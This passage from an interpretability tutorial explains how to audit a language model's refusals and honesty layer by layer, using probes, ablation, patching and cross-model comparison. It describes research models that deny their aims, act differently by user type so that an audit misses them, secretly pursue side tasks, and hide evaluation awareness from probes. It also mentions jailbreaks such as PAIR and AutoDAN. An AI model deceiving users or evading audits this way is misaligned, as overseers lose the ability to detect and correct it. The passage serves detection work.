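Ablation can also fail because a later layer takes over only when an earlier one is missing. Suppose that in the network before fine-tuning, layer 3 can recognise harmful requests too, and if layer 2 adds less than 5 points to the score, layer 3 makes up the difference. Normally layer 2 adds 6, so layer 3 adds nothing and looks irrelevant. If we remove layer 2, layer 3 adds 5, R ends at 2, and the network still refuses. The score falls by only 1, although layer 2 had contributed 6, because layer 3 replaces 5 of those points, an effect called self-repair.

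*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported such compensation in language models. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with damage. The study also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, the late MLPs may lower its score by less, which would look like repair even though no layer has taken over the lost computation.

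*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads, including those of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed it, as did some in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain to compensate. The repair was imperfect, so ablating these heads usually left a small but noticeable change in the logits.

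That remainder is useful to an auditor. In the example above, removing layer 2 changes the score but not the output. Recording changes in the score and in what each later layer adds can therefore reveal a component whose removal leaves the output unchanged. Both studies used ordinary text or factual recall, so they don't show how strongly refusals or lies recover after ablation.

### Readable at one depth, influential at another

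The layer where a probe best detects a concept may not be the layer where changing that concept has the most effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) tested this in *Encoded Early, Used Late* using the expertise of a model's conversation partner, which the model has to infer. They had Llama-3.3-70B write 28 dialogues in which two speakers planned a research project without stating their credentials. The speakers' expertise ranged from high-school student to professor across the dialogues. They then read the model's state at every fourth of its 80 layers, just before a speaker's next turn.

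A linear probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, where its accuracy was 79%, compared with 25% for guessing. By layer 40 it did little better than chance. A baseline that used only surface features of the text reached 32%, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probe's accuracy at layer 8.

For the causal test, the researchers took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise. They added the difference between the two states at one layer and measured how far the last layer moved:

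E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Here p is a last-layer probe's confidence that the partner has the source dialogue's level of expertise. E is 0 if the change had no effect on this readout and 1 if it carried through completely. E was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Late changes also replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none.

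Part of this pattern may come from the method. A change made late has fewer layers in which to fade, and after a change at layer 8, attention can still bring in the original partner's style from earlier messages. The last-layer probe is also a questionable measure, because expertise was barely decodable at that depth. But random vectors of the same size showed no comparable rise with depth, and the change in next tokens doesn't depend on a probe. The study covers only one model, reading dialogues that a version of the same model wrote. Its results are still a clear reason not to choose where to intervene by probe accuracy alone.

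Concepts also tend to form over a range of layers. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, including certainty, sentiment and moral valence, through 35 models. How well a concept could be separated often peaked at several layers, so the "best layer" may be only the highest peak. The data did not support Henry's prediction that intervening in the middle of such a range would work best. In models that stored a concept redundantly, suppressing it had much the same effect at different layers. Henry measured the interventions' effects on the geometry of the models' internal states, not on their behaviour. The current version of the paper retracts some claims from the first.

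The best layer to probe in one model may not be the best in another, even in the same family. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* looked for the layer where a probe could best detect whether a model recognised that it was being evaluated. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, that layer was late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones.

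### A successful edit does not identify the location

Researchers studying factual knowledge met this problem several years ago when using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In causal tracing, the researcher adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer produces the answer. The researcher then restores the original state at one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The layer where restoring the state helped most seemed the natural place to edit a fact.

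Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results predict editing success for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the editing method's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

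Tracing and editing test different things. We could make the three-layer network refuse harmless requests by changing what layer 1 writes, how layer 2 reads it, or what layer 3 adds, regardless of which layer normally carries the information. In GPT-J, editing worked well on average at every tested layer except the last.

The layers that tracing identifies can still overlap with those where edits work best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared conventional language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in several steps. In both kinds, tracing identified early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, and edits worked best in an overlapping but not identical range. Park and Jo still chose the layers for each model by trying the edits, so tracing can narrow the search but doesn't replace testing.

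In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) report a more troubling case involving truthfulness. They used probes to pick the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

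They then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by fine-tuning a small correction restricted to those heads. With this edit, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five each worked as well as the full fine-tune, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads' original advantage had come from the weak edit, whose direction was estimated from the same states as the probes. An intervention at a suspected site therefore needs a comparison with an equally well optimised intervention at random sites.

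### One layer compared with several

If behaviours take several routes, reading several layers should help. For judging whether statements are true, it helps a little.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, trained a probe at every layer of six models and averaged the scores across layers. On three benchmarks of true and false statements, the average beat the single layer chosen on the training data in all 18 cases, by 0.55 to 5.15 percentage points of AUROC. The mean AUROC was 89.7% for the average and 87.5% for the single layer. Choosing one layer was also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, five splits of the training data led to five different choices. Learning a separate weight for each layer did not improve on the plain average, and with a sixteenth of the data it did worse in every case.

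The advantage almost disappears with the right single layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on three datasets.

| What the detector read | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The middle layer | 0.941 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| The best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Five layers chosen by cross-validation, averaged | 0.954 |

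Most of the benefit here comes from not having to guess the layer. The gain over the middle layer is small, but it cuts false alarms by 15–20% at a setting that catches 90% of errors. Lee and Yoshinaga, in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, got a similar result with much less information per layer. At each layer, they used the logit lens to score six words, such as "True" and "Incorrect", and discarded the rest of the state. This gave 90.7% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 90.5% for a probe on the best layer's full state. On the other five models, it was slightly worse than the probe.

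All three studies concern factual errors, which a model can make without lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied deception and sabotage in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant stated something it had reason to believe was false. Every probe used six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the network's depth. The simplest design averaged the results of six linear probes, each reading one token at one layer. The most flexible was a small transformer that read all six layers and many tokens together.

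The test used agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing the one the user had asked for. On Kimi K3, the two designs that read layers and tokens jointly reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other. Because the joint designs also read more tokens, we can't attribute the gain to layers alone. The test compared ways of combining six layers, so it doesn't show how well the best single layer would have done.

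*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compares reading one stage of refusal with reading two. Its diagnostic, Sentinel, calculates two scores before the model starts to answer. The recognition score averages the outputs of harm probes over selected attention layers, and the writing score averages how much selected MLPs raise the refusal evidence. A classifier uses the features behind these scores to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse. It then adds a reminder about safety, a reminder about helpfulness, both or neither.

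Weng's team tested Sentinel on eight models with three kinds of prompt: jailbreaks that had worked, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests the model had wrongly refused.

| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Ordinary requests refused | Previously refused harmless requests still refused | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 61.6% |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
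| Sentinel, recognition only | 39.9% | 0.0% | 74.3% | 38.1% |
| Sentinel, writing only | 37.2% | 0.3% | 67.5% | 35.0% |
| Sentinel, both scores | 35.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% | 30.3% |

Using both scores gave the lowest mean error, mostly by reducing unnecessary refusals. Some of the improvement may come from giving the classifier more inputs. Since each score already draws on several layers, the result supports measuring two stages of the computation, not just adding layers at the same stage.

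The two scores also distinguish between kinds of failure. ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in other tasks, produced low recognition scores and relatively low writing scores. Two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, produced higher recognition scores but weak writing scores. A developer might respond to ReNeLLM by improving how the model detects harm, and to PAIR and AutoDAN by strengthening the link from harm to refusal. The output alone doesn't show which fix is needed, because all three attacks produce a harmful answer.

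### An audit in six steps

The order of the steps below matters because each step helps the auditor interpret the next. The refusal audit concerns the model that refuses questions about bleach, and the honesty audit concerns the customer-service model from the first section, which falsely denies that a product was recalled.

| Step | Refusal audit measures | Honesty audit measures | Error it catches |
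|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the behaviour and the controls | Refusals of harmless and harmful requests, with and without bleach | Denials about recalled and never-recalled products, and answers in a neutral setting | Confusing a topic with a danger, or a false belief with a lie |
| 2. Read the concept by layer and position | Harm, from the word "bleach" to the start of the answer | The recall, from the product's name to the start of the answer | Looking in the wrong place |
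| 3. Intervene on the concept | Change in refusals after removing or inserting harm | Change in denials after removing or inserting the recall | Treating a readable concept as one the model uses |
| 4. Measure the late readout | Support for refusing in the last layers, and full answers | Support for the true and false answers in the last layers, and full answers | Missing a bypass or a changed readout |
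| 5. Cross with the base model | Refusals when one model's late layers follow the other's earlier ones | Denials in the same combinations | Blaming one half of the network for a change that needs both |
| 6. Test held-out prompts | New products, indirect wording, other languages | Negated questions, other user types, long conversations | Trusting a detector that works only on the prompts used to build it |

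The first step mainly takes people's time. For the refusal audit, prompts that vary harm and the word "bleach" independently separate d from b in the three-layer example. The honesty audit needs evidence that the model doesn't believe its denials. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each question ten times without pressure and kept it only if all ten answers agreed. They then hinted at a different answer and sampled each prompt up to 16 times, so a single question could require 26 answers.

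A probe's training examples should be chosen as carefully as its layer. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-plays. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, far more than the choice of layer. An auditor with a weak probe should therefore try different training prompts before trying more layers.

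Reading a model's states at every layer takes little compute once the prompts exist, because one run supplies them all. Lee and colleagues scored all the layers of a model on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds on a single GPU, and training the final five probes took about 5 more seconds. Depth matters more for some lies than others. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared layers 20% and 66% of the way through a model, and most probes did better at the deeper layer on lies in which the model plays a role or keeps a secret. A search over many layers and positions will turn up some good scores by luck, so the auditor should choose the layer and position using half of the prompts and report the accuracy on the other half.

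Interventions take much more compute. Testing 100 prompts at 32 layers and 10 positions takes 32,000 runs, and a control with random directions doubles that. Starting with blocks of four layers reduces the number by three quarters. Removing the concept and inserting it are both worth testing. In the fine-tuned three-layer network, removing danger from a harmful bleach request leaves the refusal in place, but inserting d = 2 into a harmless request that doesn't mention bleach raises R from −3 to 3. The insertion shows that the network can use the concept, although the removal alone suggests that it doesn't.

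For the late readout, the auditor can apply a lens to the saved states, which takes little compute. Generating full answers takes more, since an answer of 200 tokens requires about 200 passes through the model, but full answers show whether a shift in the scores changes what the user reads. The auditor learns most by holding the suspected concept at its harmless value and measuring how much of the bad behaviour remains. In the three-layer network, the harmless bleach question still gives R = 2 with d fixed at 0, so the refusal must come from something other than d. In a language model, a remaining effect could also mean that the chosen direction captures only part of the concept.

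Crossing requires the base model's weights, which outside auditors may not have, and enough memory for both models. The four-cell comparison takes four runs per prompt at one boundary. The auditor can reuse the two unmixed runs at every boundary, so five boundaries take 12 runs per prompt. In the three-layer network, the new layer 3 adds 5 points after either model's earlier layers, so the interaction is zero and the auditor can study that layer by itself.

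Comparing probe scores between the two models is less conclusive. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that truth probes lose accuracy more sharply in the late layers of base models than in those of chat models, so a difference between the two models' scores at a late layer may be a normal result of post-training. Ideally, the comparison would also include a model that was fine-tuned from the same base but lacks the suspected flaw.

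Testing a probe on a held-out kind of prompt can reveal failures that the original kind didn't. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked false statements above true ones, as Laubrock's did, but probes from the middle layers handled both simple and negated statements.

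The setting can matter as much as the wording. Hollinsworth's team trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny this aim. With a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, their probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free-tier users, no more than its false-alarm rate, so an audit conducted entirely from a free account would have cleared the model. The researchers suggest that the model in its free-tier role may not "believe" it has the aim.

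The steps that read or change a concept can fail if training has made the behaviour so automatic that it bypasses readable concepts, as with Sonnet 4.5's line breaks. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave that recognition out of its written reasoning. The sign labelled each answer by whether the model had recognised a test.

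The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal states before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 Jacobian lens scores averaged over layers 24 to 58, and activation oracles at three depths. None predicted it reliably, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues such as the format of exam questions. The methods may have failed because training linked those cues directly to the sign, much as layer 3 links the word "bleach" to a refusal, or because the researchers had built the methods on the original model, before this training.

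In both cases, covering more layers was not enough. An auditor who suspects such a bypass can still compare outputs on controlled prompts and cross the model with its base, because neither test requires a readable concept.
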